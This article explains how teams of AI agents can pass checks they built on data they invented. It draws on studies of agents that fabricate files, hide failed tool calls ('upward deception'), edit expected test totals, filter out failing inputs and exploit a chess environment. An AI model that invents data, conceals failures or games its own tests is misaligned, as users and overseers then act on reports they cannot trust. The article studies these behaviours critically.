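# Self-validating AI agents: how multi-agent systems pass checks on data they made themselves

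## What it means for a team of AI agents to check its own work

Self-validation means judging work by inputs or checks that came from whoever did the work. A team of AI agents can, on its own, write a program, invent the data it runs on, write and run the tests, and report that the job is done. Human programmers also test their own code, often on made-up data, and there is nothing wrong with that. Self-validation becomes a problem when someone outside the team relies on the report and cannot tell whether the program works on data the team did not make.

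### Agents and teams

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a shell, browser or file editor, reads the result, and chooses the next step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines an agent in nearly the same way.

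The model by itself only produces text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the software around it, which engineers call scaffolding: code that turns the model's text into actions and feeds back the results, connections to tools, and some kind of memory. An agent therefore learns about the world only through what its tools return. A folder of invoices can look the same to it whether a supplier issued them or another agent wrote them.

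A team, or multi-agent system, is several agents with separate roles or contexts working on one task. In the most common layout, an orchestrator splits up the task and hands the parts to subagents, which report back. In Anthropic's research system, for example, a lead agent plans the search, starts subagents that look in different places at the same time, and combines what they return. In an internal test in 2025, Anthropic found that such a team beat a single agent by 90%, though teams typically used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as an ordinary chat. By March 2026, the developer Simon Willison had listed documentation for this layout in several coding tools, and according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the company's coding agent Codex now has it on by default.

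Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a less centralised, experimental setup in which a lead and its teammates share a task list and write to each other's mailboxes, which are files on disk. Each teammate starts with the project's general instructions and a prompt from the lead, but not the lead's earlier conversation. When a teammate stops, the software sends its final answer to the lead.

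The agents have different information, and most of what each one has about the others' work comes from short messages and shared files. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent typically accepts another agent's flawed output as a valid starting point. In their example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K, and a purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, where a person would probably have asked about the number first.

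### How a team decides that it has finished

Unlike a conventional program, which stops when it runs out of instructions, an agent can always take another step, so someone or something has to decide when it should stop. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent makes this decision by reviewing the subagents' findings and judging whether they are sufficient.

In a Claude Code team, the task list partly determines whether work counts as finished. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and when a teammate completes one, the software automatically releases any task that was waiting for it. Anthropic warns that teammates sometimes forget to mark finished work as completed, and that the lead sometimes declares the whole job finished while tasks remain open. A script can block a task from being marked completed, but only if the user adds one.

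Other products let the user state a completion condition. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a condition that specifies what should be true at the end, how to check it, and what must stay unchanged along the way. Claude Code has a similar command. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a second, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation so far after each turn, then decides whether the goal is met, not yet met, or impossible. This second model doesn't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the working agent's own output can demonstrate, such as a passing test run. The second model therefore judges the work using evidence supplied by the agent that did it.

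A verifier, an agent that accepts or rejects what a worker produced, can also try the product itself. This is a far more demanding check than reading a conversation, although verifiers still make mistakes. An engineer at Anthropic described such a team in March 2026. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator wrote the application, and an evaluator clicked through the running result as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as "done"; one stage had 27 criteria. Still, the agents set these criteria themselves, working from a specification that another agent had expanded from a few sentences.

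### Checks, tests and stand-ins

A check is any procedure that returns pass or fail. Examples include a program that confirms a file is in the right format, a minimum score, and a verifier's verdict. The usual check in software is the unit test, a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program on a fixed input and compares the result with an expected answer. A unit test for an invoice reader might supply an invoice for 1,250 euros and confirm that the reader returns 1250.

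Passing a check is evidence about the input tested and possibly about similar ones. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess program written by a team of agents called ChatDev. The program passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but no one had tested it against the rules of chess, so it still had faults that made it unusable. Compiling is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. Proxies tend to become less reliable measures of their goals once someone works to satisfy them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

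Tests also need something to run on. A mock is a stand-in for a real component or service that returns prepared answers during a test. Synthetic data is generated by a program or a model rather than collected from the world. Both are ordinary engineering, since a test of payment software shouldn't move money and a test suite shouldn't fail whenever a distant server is slow.

*Independent Test Generation for RESTful APIs* (2025) is a good example of this practice. It presents TECTON, a tool that uses a language model to write tests for web services. These tests often have to request a particular record by its identifier, a long string that the model has almost no chance of producing correctly by itself. TECTON searches the code for the developers' mock data and gives the model a sample. If it finds none, it generates records from the database schema, which describes what the database contains,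 so their structure comes from the real system. Using this data to reach more of the code raised test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, by up to 20%.

How well a mock stands in for a real component depends on what its author knows about that component. Agents often have to write mocks for components they cannot inspect, and these mocks can run without error yet behave differently from the real components. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) recreated this situation by deleting the real components' code from the agents' workspace.

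Synthetic data is legitimate when it suits the purpose and the team tells the people who rely on it that it is synthetic. Fabrication means presenting invented data as if someone had obtained, measured or computed it.

To find out which it was, an investigator needs the trace, which is the recorded sequence of an agent's tool calls, their results and its messages. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. An agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A user who reads only the agent's last message doesn't see the rest of the trace or the outcome.

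### The invoice reader

Suppose a company asks a team of agents to write a program that downloads invoices from a supplier's server every night and enters their totals in the accounts. It tells the team to keep working until all tests pass, but the agents cannot reach the server.

| Step | What the user sees | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to fetch invoices | A task, "collect invoices", in progress | The connection timed out and no invoice arrived |
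| The same agent writes sample invoices | The task marked completed, and a folder of twenty files | The agent made up all twenty, with amounts in the style 1,250.00 |
| A second agent writes the parser, the part that finds the total in each file | A second task marked completed | The parser deletes commas before it reads a number, which suits the samples |
| A third agent runs the tests | "20 passed" | The tests did pass, with a mock in place of the server and with expected totals that the first agent invented |
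| The orchestrator reports | "The invoice reader is complete. All 20 tests pass." | The program has never read a real invoice |

The supplier uses the continental European format and writes the same amount as 1.250,00. The parser deletes the comma, reads the result as 1.25000, and enters €1.25 in the accounts without raising an error.

The orchestrator's second sentence is accurate, since twenty tests exist and all of them pass. A second model judging from the conversation whether "all tests pass" would see the test output and rule that the team had met the condition. But the orchestrator's claim of "complete" is false, and the fact that shows this is several steps back, in the first agent's trace.

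Suppose the orchestrator had written: "The parser passes 20 tests on sample invoices that we wrote ourselves, because the supplier's server did not respond. It has not yet read a real one." The files, code and test results would be the same, but the user would know to ask the supplier for one real invoice, which would reveal the comma problem in minutes. The difference between disclosed and undisclosed substitution is whether the person who will act on the result learns of it. A comment reading "generated for testing" at the top of a sample file does not count as disclosure if the user never opens the file.

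Some substitutes are useless even when they are disclosed. If the company had asked how much it spent with the supplier last year, invented invoices would not help, however they were labeled, and the right answer would be that the server did not respond.

### Error, substitution and deception

An agent can arrive at that final report by honest error, meaning that it takes bad material for good. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, made tools fail on purpose and compared the agents' answers with the correct ones. In one case a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars; the right figure was 48,750. The authors' term for this is silent ingestion: the agent accepts the faulty data on first contact and builds its answer on top. Nothing in such a run need point to an intention to mislead.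 (Their experiment is also a fair example of a disclosed mock. It used a local server with prepared replies so that others could repeat the runs, and real files and databases where realistic errors mattered.)

Agents had a better chance of noticing the problem when a server failed. Kaynar and colleagues found that when the fault was a network error, 58% of runs still ended with the right answer and 28% ended in an honest failure, such as a report that the data was unavailable. In the remaining 14%, the agent asserted something wrong or unsupported. The researchers label all of these cases fabrication, which is broader than the definition above because it includes honest mistakes. The invoice team is worse off than those agents, because each task in the experiment had another route to the answer and retrying after a network error worked half the time.

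In undisclosed substitution, the trace shows that the agent had noticed it lacked the real data. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a run in which Meta's Llama 4 Maverick could not get its code to read a data file. The model remarked that it could calculate the answer if it had the data, then gave hypothetical values as its final answer. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a flight-booking site would not open. The agent decided to "create mock reservation details" and add the flights to the user's calendar, on the grounds that it was in a demonstration environment. It had guessed correctly, and the step does little harm in a demonstration, but a real traveller with the same calendar entries would have gone to the airport without a ticket.

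Deception is deliberate only if the agent leaves out or misstates the substitution in order to get the work accepted. In the invoice case, the evidence might be reasoning about how to keep the user from noticing, or a change to the files' dates to make them look like downloads. The missing disclosure alone would not be enough evidence, because an agent may simply fail to pass a detail on. Reid and colleagues concentrated on unreliability because they judged that most of the risk to organisations came from agents that were not capable enough, and less from strategic deception. They wrote that in July 2025, about the models of the time, and told readers to keep watching the evidence on deception as models improved.

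A team of agents can mislead a user even if no agent meant to deceive. The first agent may tell the orchestrator that it made up the invoices, and the orchestrator may drop that sentence while condensing three messages into one. The user then reads "All 20 tests pass" without learning about the substitution that the first agent disclosed, and the accounts still show 1.25.

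## Why a self-made check can be passed without doing the task

The invoice team's program passed all twenty of the team's tests but still entered €1.25 for a bill of €1,250. A short calculation shows how this can happen and how much a reader should trust a team that reports passing its own tests on its own data.

### Three gaps between the report and the truth

Take the finished program and give it inputs one at a time. For each input, let t be 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails. Let Q be inputs of the kind the team makes for itself, and P the real ones. E_Q[c] is then the average of c over the team's inputs, or the rate at which the program passes the check on them. E_P[t] is the rate at which the program is right on real inputs. The user wants to know E_P[t] but sees only R, the success rate that the team reports. The difference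 between the two splits into three parts:

R − E_P[t] = (R − E_Q[c]) + (E_Q[c] − E_P[c]) + (E_P[c] − E_P[t])

The equation holds whatever the numbers are, because E_Q[c] and E_P[c] each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

- The report gap, R − E_Q[c], is the difference between what the team reports and how the program does on the team's own check and inputs.
- The input gap, E_Q[c] − E_P[c], is large when the team's inputs are easier than the real ones.
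- The check gap, E_P[c] − E_P[t], is positive when the check passes wrong work more often than it fails correct work.

Suppose the company now has several suppliers, and 60% of the real invoices use the format that the parser expects. The parser reads only those correctly. It is right on 98% of the invoices the team makes up, because the agent writes nearly all of them in the expected format. The three teams below all use this parser, and each reports 100% success. The gaps are in percentage points.

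| What the team did | Report gap | Input gap | Check gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared the parser's totals with correct ones, on made-up invoices | 100 − 98 = 2 | 98 − 60 = 38 | 60 − 60 = 0 |
| Checked only that the parser returned a number, on made-up invoices | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 − 95 = 5 | 95 − 60 = 35 |
| Compared the totals with correct ones on real invoices, then reported 100% anyway | 100 − 60 = 40 | 60 − 60 = 0 | 60 − 60 = 0 |

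Every row adds up to 40, but the teams need different remedies. Testing on real invoices would expose the parser's errors in the top row but do little for the team in the middle row, which needs a stricter test. In the bottom row, someone has to compare the report with the trace. A report gap isn't necessarily dishonest. A parser that is right 98% of the time often scores ten out of ten, so the two-point gap in the top row may be luck.

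The gaps can also be negative. An audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests coding agents on reviving old software, found 28 defects in its own verifiers. Of these, 24 caused correct work to fail and two allowed incorrect work to pass. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. A negative check gap can cancel a positive input gap, so a reported figure may be right by accident. The same paper describes a task that required solving partial differential equations, but a program could pass its check without solving any. The three strongest models had written real solvers, but passing the check was not evidence that they had.

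Learning theory has a similar equation. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) splits a trained model's excess error into three terms, one of which arises because training uses a finite sample instead of the real distribution. These terms are never negative, so they cannot offset one another in this way.

Human organisations have these gaps too. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) describe how hospitals responded when England's health service set targets for emergency waiting times. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were seen that quickly. Some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances, or moved stretchers into hallways and counted them as beds. This is mostly a check gap, because the figures may have been accurate but no longer measured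 how long people waited.

### How much a pass should change a reader's mind

Suppose the team tries the faulty parser on ten invoices and requires all ten totals to be right. If the cases are independent, the parser passes this check with probability 0.98^10 (about 0.82) on made-up invoices and 0.60^10 (about 0.006) on real ones.

Agents usually try again after a failure. Suppose the team draws ten fresh invoices for each try, makes up to five tries, and stops at the first pass. With the same parser, the chance of a pass on made-up invoices rises to 1 − (1 − 0.82)^5, or about 0.9998. On real invoices it rises to 1 − (1 − 0.006)^5, or about 0.03. Retrying is much less likely to produce a pass on real invoices, but after about 115 tries the faulty parser would have an even chance of having passed once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "score-shopping" for rerunning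 a test with no randomness until it passes. It accepts retries after an environment fault, such as a timeout, if the record shows that the program and the test stayed the same.

Now take a reader who thinks it equally likely that the parser is correct or that it is the faulty one above. Suppose a correct parser passes ten cases 99% of the time, since a test sometimes contains a mistake of its own. Bayes' rule gives the reader's new belief after a pass on made-up invoices:

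P(correct | pass) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.82) ≈ 0.55

A pass on the self-made invoices raises the reader's confidence that the parser is correct from 50% to only about 55%, because a faulty parser would pass nearly as often as a correct one, with probability 0.82. On real invoices that probability falls to 0.006, so a pass would raise confidence to about 99.4%. If the team took up to five tries and mentioned only the last, a self-made pass should leave the reader at 50%, while a pass on real invoices would still justify about 97%.

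The team could instead write a new parser after each failure. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) separates this kind of search from repeated checks of a single answer, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for it. Let s be the probability that the check accepts a given attempt, and a the probability that the attempt is both accepted and correct. If the system submits a random one of the accepted attempts, the probability of submitting a correct one after N attempts is

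S_N = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, this approaches a/s and never exceeds it. If half of the team's parsers are correct, a/s is the same 55% that Bayes' rule gave, so writing a thousand parsers doesn't help. If only one in ten is correct, the limit is 12% with made-up invoices and 95% with real ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training data for mathematics, finding that an accepted solution is more likely to be a false pass when the model is weaker at the problem. Iyengar shows how often a weak selection step can miss correct answers. When the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated many answers to a set of mathematics problems, at least one was right for 98% of the problems, but a majority vote was right for only about 43%.

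Repeating the check on the same parser and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable with real invoices but less reliable with made-up ones. With real invoices, the faulty parser has about a two-in-a-million chance of passing at least three rounds out of five. With made-up invoices, the chance is 95%, up from 82% for a single round. Majority voting strengthens whatever the check already tends to do, and with made-up invoices it tends to accept the faulty parser. The calculation also makes the team look more reliable than it is, because it treats the rounds as independent, and agents often share the same errors.

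### Four ways in which optimization spoils a proxy

The input gap in the invoice example appeared before anyone tried to raise a score, because an agent guessed the format wrong. Goodhart's law applies once a team optimizes, meaning that it searches for a higher score by retrying, choosing among candidates or rewriting. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Thomas and Uminsky trace the remark to central banks in the early 1970s, which targeted monetary measures that had moved steadily with inflation and in most cases saw the relationship break down.

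*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. The mildest is regressional. A high score reflects both quality and luck, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose an orchestrator has twenty subagents each write a parser. Each parser is right on 90% of invoices, and their mistakes are unrelated. The orchestrator tests them on ten samples and keeps the one that does best. At least one will almost certainly score ten out of ten, and the orchestrator will report 100% for a parser that is right 90% of the time. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an estimate that allows for luck would remove this predictable overestimate, provided the estimator starts from realistic assumptions.

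Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search reaches a region where the proxy and the goal are no longer correlated. Among ordinary parsers, the faster ones may well be better written. But if a team generates thousands of variants and keeps the fastest, it may end up with one that reads only the first number on the page. Demski and Garrabrant find this form of Goodhart especially worrying because the problem may not show up in a mild search.

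A team can also change the proxy directly without getting closer to the goal, which is the causal variant. An agent that changes a test's expected total to match what the parser returned raises the pass rate without improving the parser. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who alters students' grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a less blatant example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a system that rewards length gets longer answers that are no better.

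In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example, possibly a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In a team of AI agents, the orchestrator might announce that it will accept any part whose tests pass. A worker that was rewarded in training for getting work accepted could then write tests that its code cannot fail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this variant out in 2022 because the models it studied were too weak for such strategies, but warned that later models might be capable of them. By 2025, some were. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which reasoning models, told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the chess environment once they judged the opponent too strong.

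Demski and Garrabrant expect the variants to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimization gets stronger. They add that a large enough search will contain candidates that behave adversarially, so the adversary need not come from outside. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" hardly seems to be what Goodhart had in mind. Both complaints are fair, but the distinctions are useful in practice because testing on new samples exposes a parser that passed by luck but doesn't stop an agent from editing the expected totals again.

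Whether more optimization is useless or harmful depends on how often there are very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* and call the two outcomes weak and strong Goodhart. When extreme discrepancies are common enough, the highest scores come almost entirely from the discrepancy. Maier and colleagues think the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and argue for limiting optimization. That is a judgement, since the proofs cover particular families of distributions and nobody can measure the discrepancy from a goal that nobody can write down. The theorems also don't transfer directly to a pass/fail check, which has no extreme scores. A more useful measure for such a check is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which was 45% in the example above.

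### Failures between agents

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends the taxonomy to systems with several agents. It defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could have succeeded in other circumstances damages its own outcome because of what other agents do. None of the agents has to be malicious. The paper lists five modes, shown here with examples from an invoice team.

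| Mode | What happens | In an invoice team |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Separate changes add up to something no agent foresaw | Five agents each delete one awkward sample, and no invoice in the European format remains |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Two agents keep rewriting the same mock server to suit their own code |
| Adversarial optimization | One agent exploits a known weakness in another's model of the world | A worker learns that the verifier opens only ten files, and makes those ten work |
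| Input spoofing and filtering | One agent supplies false evidence or withholds true evidence | An agent hands over invented invoices as downloads, or removes real ones that fail |
| Goal co-option | One agent controls something that another relies on | An agent with access to the verifier's files changes the expected totals |

Accidental steering and coordination failure need several agents, and adversarial optimization needs two with different goals. A lone agent can produce the effect of goal co-option if it can edit its own tests. Spoofing needs a recipient who doesn't know where the data came from, such as a teammate that sees only the folder of invoices. If the recipient is the user, one agent is enough.

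In Manheim's model of spoofing, a victim learns about the world from public data, and an opponent plants made-up events in that data. In a more active version, the victim chooses what to collect, and the opponent prepares sources that look useful. The invoice team has no opponent, but the information flows in the same way. If the agent writing the parser looks for evidence by asking the first agent for more examples with large amounts, it receives more of the first agent's guesses.

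Filtering is harder to notice because every remaining item can be real. Suppose a team obtains 100 real invoices, and the parser reads 60 of them correctly. An agent then sets aside 39 of the failures as "corrupt files", which raises the parser's score to 60 out of 61, or 98%. The input gap has returned, since the remaining invoices no longer resemble the ones that will arrive. A rule against invented data would not have prevented this, but a record of which files the agent dropped and why might have.

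The closest match to self-validation in the paper is a problem that Manheim credits to the writer Cathy O'Neil and leaves outside the five modes. A system predicts more crime in certain districts, the police send more patrols there, the patrols find more crime, and the new figures seem to confirm the prediction. Even a single system can thus end up checking its predictions partly against data it helped to produce.

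### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy could make things worse by the true measure. Their definition compares policies, a policy being a complete rule for how to act in each situation. Write J₁(π) for the score that policy π can expect on the proxy and J₂(π) for its expected score on the true goal. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

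J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true score. The invoice check meets this condition if the team could also have written a more careful parser that scores 95% on both the team's samples and real invoices. The faulty parser scores higher than the careful one on the samples (98% to 95%) but lower on real invoices (60% to 95%).

A proxy can leave something out without becoming hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, no choice of rooms has a higher proxy score but a lower true score than another. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms, though it earns half as many true points.

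Once the robot may also choose between policies at random, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true score does, or if one of the two scores rates all policies the same. Suppose some policy lies 40% of the way from the worst policy to the best by the proxy, and 60% of the way by the true score. A robot that flips a fair coin at the start to choose between the best policy and the worst lies at 50% on both. It beats the original policy on the proxy but does worse on the true score, so the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this result for a much wider range of policy sets. For finite sets, they prove that there is always a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the goal, though a team has no particular reason to have found it.

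Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They also concede that their definition of hackability may be too strict, since it counts odd behaviour that no search would ever find. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), call it clearly too restrictive and start instead from a proxy that tracks the goal under some ordinary reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true score than the reference policy. If the company's old script read 80% of invoices correctly, and the team's samples had been a fair guide to how well ordinary parsers worked, replacing the script with a top-scoring parser that reads 60% would count as reward hacking. If the old script read only 50% correctly, the same replacement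 would not count, however misleading the report was.

In both definitions, the proxy stays fixed while the agent looks for a better policy, but a team of agents that writes its own tests can also change the tests.

### What self-made tests are evidence of

Failing a self-made test can be strong evidence that code is wrong, even when passing it is only weak evidence that the code is right. This is why programmers' tests of their own code are useful for catching crashes and regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. On ten made-up invoices, a correct parser fails 1% of the time and the faulty one 18%. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the parser is correct should therefore drop to about 5% after a failure, but rise only to about 55% after a pass.

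Crashes are easy to catch because they can be recognised without knowing the right answer, and a program that crashes on every file will also crash on invented ones. A regression test compares the program with its own earlier behaviour on the same inputs, so the inputs don't have to be realistic. However, it can't detect broken behaviour in cases the inputs leave out.

*REAgent* (2026) also provides direct evidence that imperfect tests help. Its agents fix reported software faults using tests they write themselves. The evaluation counts a test as correct only if it reproduces the fault on the original code and passes on the known correct fix. A considerable share of the tests did not meet this standard, but they still improved the repairs substantially.

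Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, found less benefit when they left the testing to the agents. They analysed 5,000 runs by six models on 500 real faults in open-source projects, using outside tests to check each repair. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the faults and fixed 71.8% of them, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and fixed 63.4%. Since models differ in many other ways, they also changed the instructions and compared each model with itself. GPT-5.2 fixed 359 faults with or without a request to write tests. Kimi K2 Thinking, told not to write any, fixed 13 fewer and read about half as many tokens. None of the four differences was statistically significant, but the loss for Kimi K2 Thinking could be as large as about six percentage points. The agents also followed the new instructions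 only part of the time and could still run the projects' existing tests, so the study doesn't show that testing is useless.

The contents of the test files suggest that the agents used them largely to see what their programs were doing. In all five models that wrote enough tests to compare, lines that print a value outnumbered lines that check one. On faults it fixed, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about twenty printing lines and five checks. A printing line shows the agent a value but cannot fail when the value is wrong. More than half of the checks required an exact expected value, which the agent usually has to supply from its own understanding of the task. Passing such a check is evidence that the program does what the agent expected on an input the agent thought of. For the invoice parser, a pass shows that it reads 1,250.00 as 1250, and rerunning the check after each change shows whether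 it still does. The faulty parser would fail every time if the tests included one real invoice for 1.250,00, with the total confirmed by someone in accounts.

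## Inventing inputs when the real ones are missing

One real invoice would have exposed the faulty parser, but the invoice team had none because the supplier's server did not respond. An agent in that position can report the problem, look for another source, or make up the missing data. If it makes up the data without saying so, all the later steps can run normally.

### From a failed download to a finished report

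Suppose a user asks an agent to download a city's annual health report, save it as health_report.txt, and work out what the city spent on vaccinations. The task can go wrong like this:

1. The agent calls the download tool, which returns a line of text such as "download failed".
2. The agent writes a report of its own and saves it as health_report.txt. It takes the topic and the file name from the request and invents a believable budget.
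3. It opens the file. The tool returns the text without an error, just as it would for a real report.
4. It finds the figures for vaccinations and adds them up.
5. It tells the user that it downloaded the report and that the city spent 4.2 million euros.

The addition in step 4 may be correct, but the total is still only what the model guessed in step 2. The user would have been better off if the model had given 4.2 million and said it was a guess, because the file makes the number look like it came from real data. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that agents also invented entire medical records and policy reports.

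Ordinary checks can find little wrong with an invented file. It has the right name and format, its totals probably add up, and its values look plausible because the model chose them to be plausible. The file's date and owner don't reveal the problem either, since the agent would have saved a real download from the same account at the same time. The only problem is where the text came from, which a plain text file doesn't record.

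The agent that wrote the file still has the error message earlier in its conversation. A second agent that receives only the file does not have that message, and it may have less reason to doubt the file because the task list shows the download as completed. To find out whether the file is real, it would have to read the first agent's trace or get the report from the city, the step that had already failed.

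A later agent might still notice that the contents look odd, but language models are also good at explaining oddities away. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate-information system that sent latitude and longitude to a biodiversity database in the wrong order for more than two years, so it received lists of species from the wrong part of the planet. When a deep-sea fish turned up in the data for a question about an inland garden, the language model wrote that the fish "signals proximity to marine systems". Such answers repeatedly passed casual human review. Data that a model invents to suit the question should be harder to spot than this real but glaringly wrong data.

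Bad data can also outlast the run that produced it. In another system, a tool received a request for data from a period that ended in the future. It returned only the data available, reported that it had covered the whole period, and stored the incomplete file under the full date range. Later requests for the same period would get the same incomplete file.

### How often agents hide the failure

Guo and colleagues measured this behaviour with 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics. They ran agents on 11 models and obstructed every task in one of five ways. They kept the instructions to ordinary requests, removing any wording that explicitly pressured the agents or warned them against fabrication.

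They call the behaviour "upward deception", after research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. Let g be the user's goal, τ the agent's trace and R_f its final report. The function Φ judges whether the task succeeded, giving 1 for success and 0 for failure, and can judge from either the report or the trace. Upward deception occurs when

Φ(R_f, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Since both values are 0 or 1, this is true only when the report describes a success and the trace shows a failure. The definition does not require intent, so it would also cover an agent that honestly mistook bad data for good data. But in the traces Guo and colleagues describe, the agent usually had clear evidence that it lacked the information. One trace contains the line "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave a specific dose, which is undisclosed substitution whether or not the agent meant to mislead anyone.

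GPT-5 scored the answers by checking whether each agent had mentioned the problem or named its real source. The table gives the averages across the 11 models.

| Obstruction | What the researchers counted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading files do not work | The agent does not mention the failure | 62.5% |
| The file opens but does not contain the answer | The agent does not mention that information is missing | 76% |
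| The requested file will not open, but one with a similar name will | The agent answers from the other file and does not mention the switch | 54% |
| There is no download tool | The agent does not mention the failed download | 72% |
| | The agent saves an invented file with no sign that it is synthetic | 22% |
| The requested file does not exist online | The agent does not mention that it could not get the file | 61% |
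| | The agent saves an invented file with no sign that it is synthetic | 45% |

Agents that did not report a failed download usually went on to the next task as if they had the file. When they had no download tool and the next question depended on the file's contents, they made up an answer in 97% of cases.

When the requested file did not exist, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus produced a fake without labelling it in 70% of tasks, while GPT-5 never did. GPT-5 still often wrote a file, but it always stated that the contents were synthetic. Guo and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI had specifically worked on reducing deception in that model. GPT-5 was less forthcoming about other obstructions, failing to mention a missing download tool in 72.5% of tasks and an irrelevant file in 75%.

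The researchers counted a hint anywhere in the invented file as honest disclosure, even if the user never opened the file, so the 45% may understate how often users would have been misled.

These figures don't measure how often agents fabricate in everyday work, because the researchers deliberately blocked every task and stopped the agents from writing code to get around the broken file readers. Kaynar and colleagues found far fewer wrong or unsupported claims after network errors, but their agents had another route to the answer, and their study counted different things. Small differences between models in the table's underlying results mean little, because each obstruction appears to have had 40 tasks, so one task moves a rate by 2.5 points. GPT-5 was both a judge and one of the models tested, although the judgements were simple. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and each worked alone.

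### What makes an agent more likely to cover up

Guo and colleagues then changed the instructions for three of the models with high rates, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Among ordinary features of a request, the answer format had the largest effect. Many tasks required the agent to pick one of several options or to reply only with a small data structure. When the researchers dropped this requirement, the share of answers that hid the problem fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM.

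If an agent may reply only "A", "B", "C" or "D", it has to break the format rule to report that a file would not open. Developers ask for fixed formats because other software has to read the answer, but when an agent keeps to the format despite such a failure, the system looks more stable than it is.

Chaining tasks had a smaller effect. The download tasks had asked the agent to fetch a file and then do something else. Without the second job, DeepSeek hid the failed download in 70% of tasks instead of 90%, and Kimi in 76% instead of 90%. GLM hardly changed. A second job gives an agent something successful to report, which may be why it leaves out the failed download. Removing that job did not make the agents invent files less often. The rate stayed at 52.5% for DeepSeek and rose by five or six points for the other two models.

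The researchers also suspected that their descriptions of the missing files were leading agents to write them, so they removed every hint about the contents. Fabrication rates changed by less than four points in either direction, evidently because an agent can guess enough from a document's title to fabricate it.

In a team, an orchestrator often asks its subagents for answers in a fixed format, and tasks are commonly chained, so that one agent's output is the next agent's input. Guo and colleagues did not test teams, but the invoice team's first agent would have faced both pressures if it had been told to return only a folder of files.

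They suggest two broader causes. One is training that favours answers that look helpful and complete. The other is that the software reports a failed tool call as a short piece of text, like any other result, often with no instruction about what to do next. The agent can then treat "file not found" as a minor setback and fill the gap from what it already knows.

Sometimes the software does not report the failure. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that after an update broke their system's literature search, the search returned "no relevant documents found" instead of an error. The agents could not disclose a failure they had not seen, and they answered without any literature. The problem went unnoticed until someone reviewed the logs and found 28 identical crashes.

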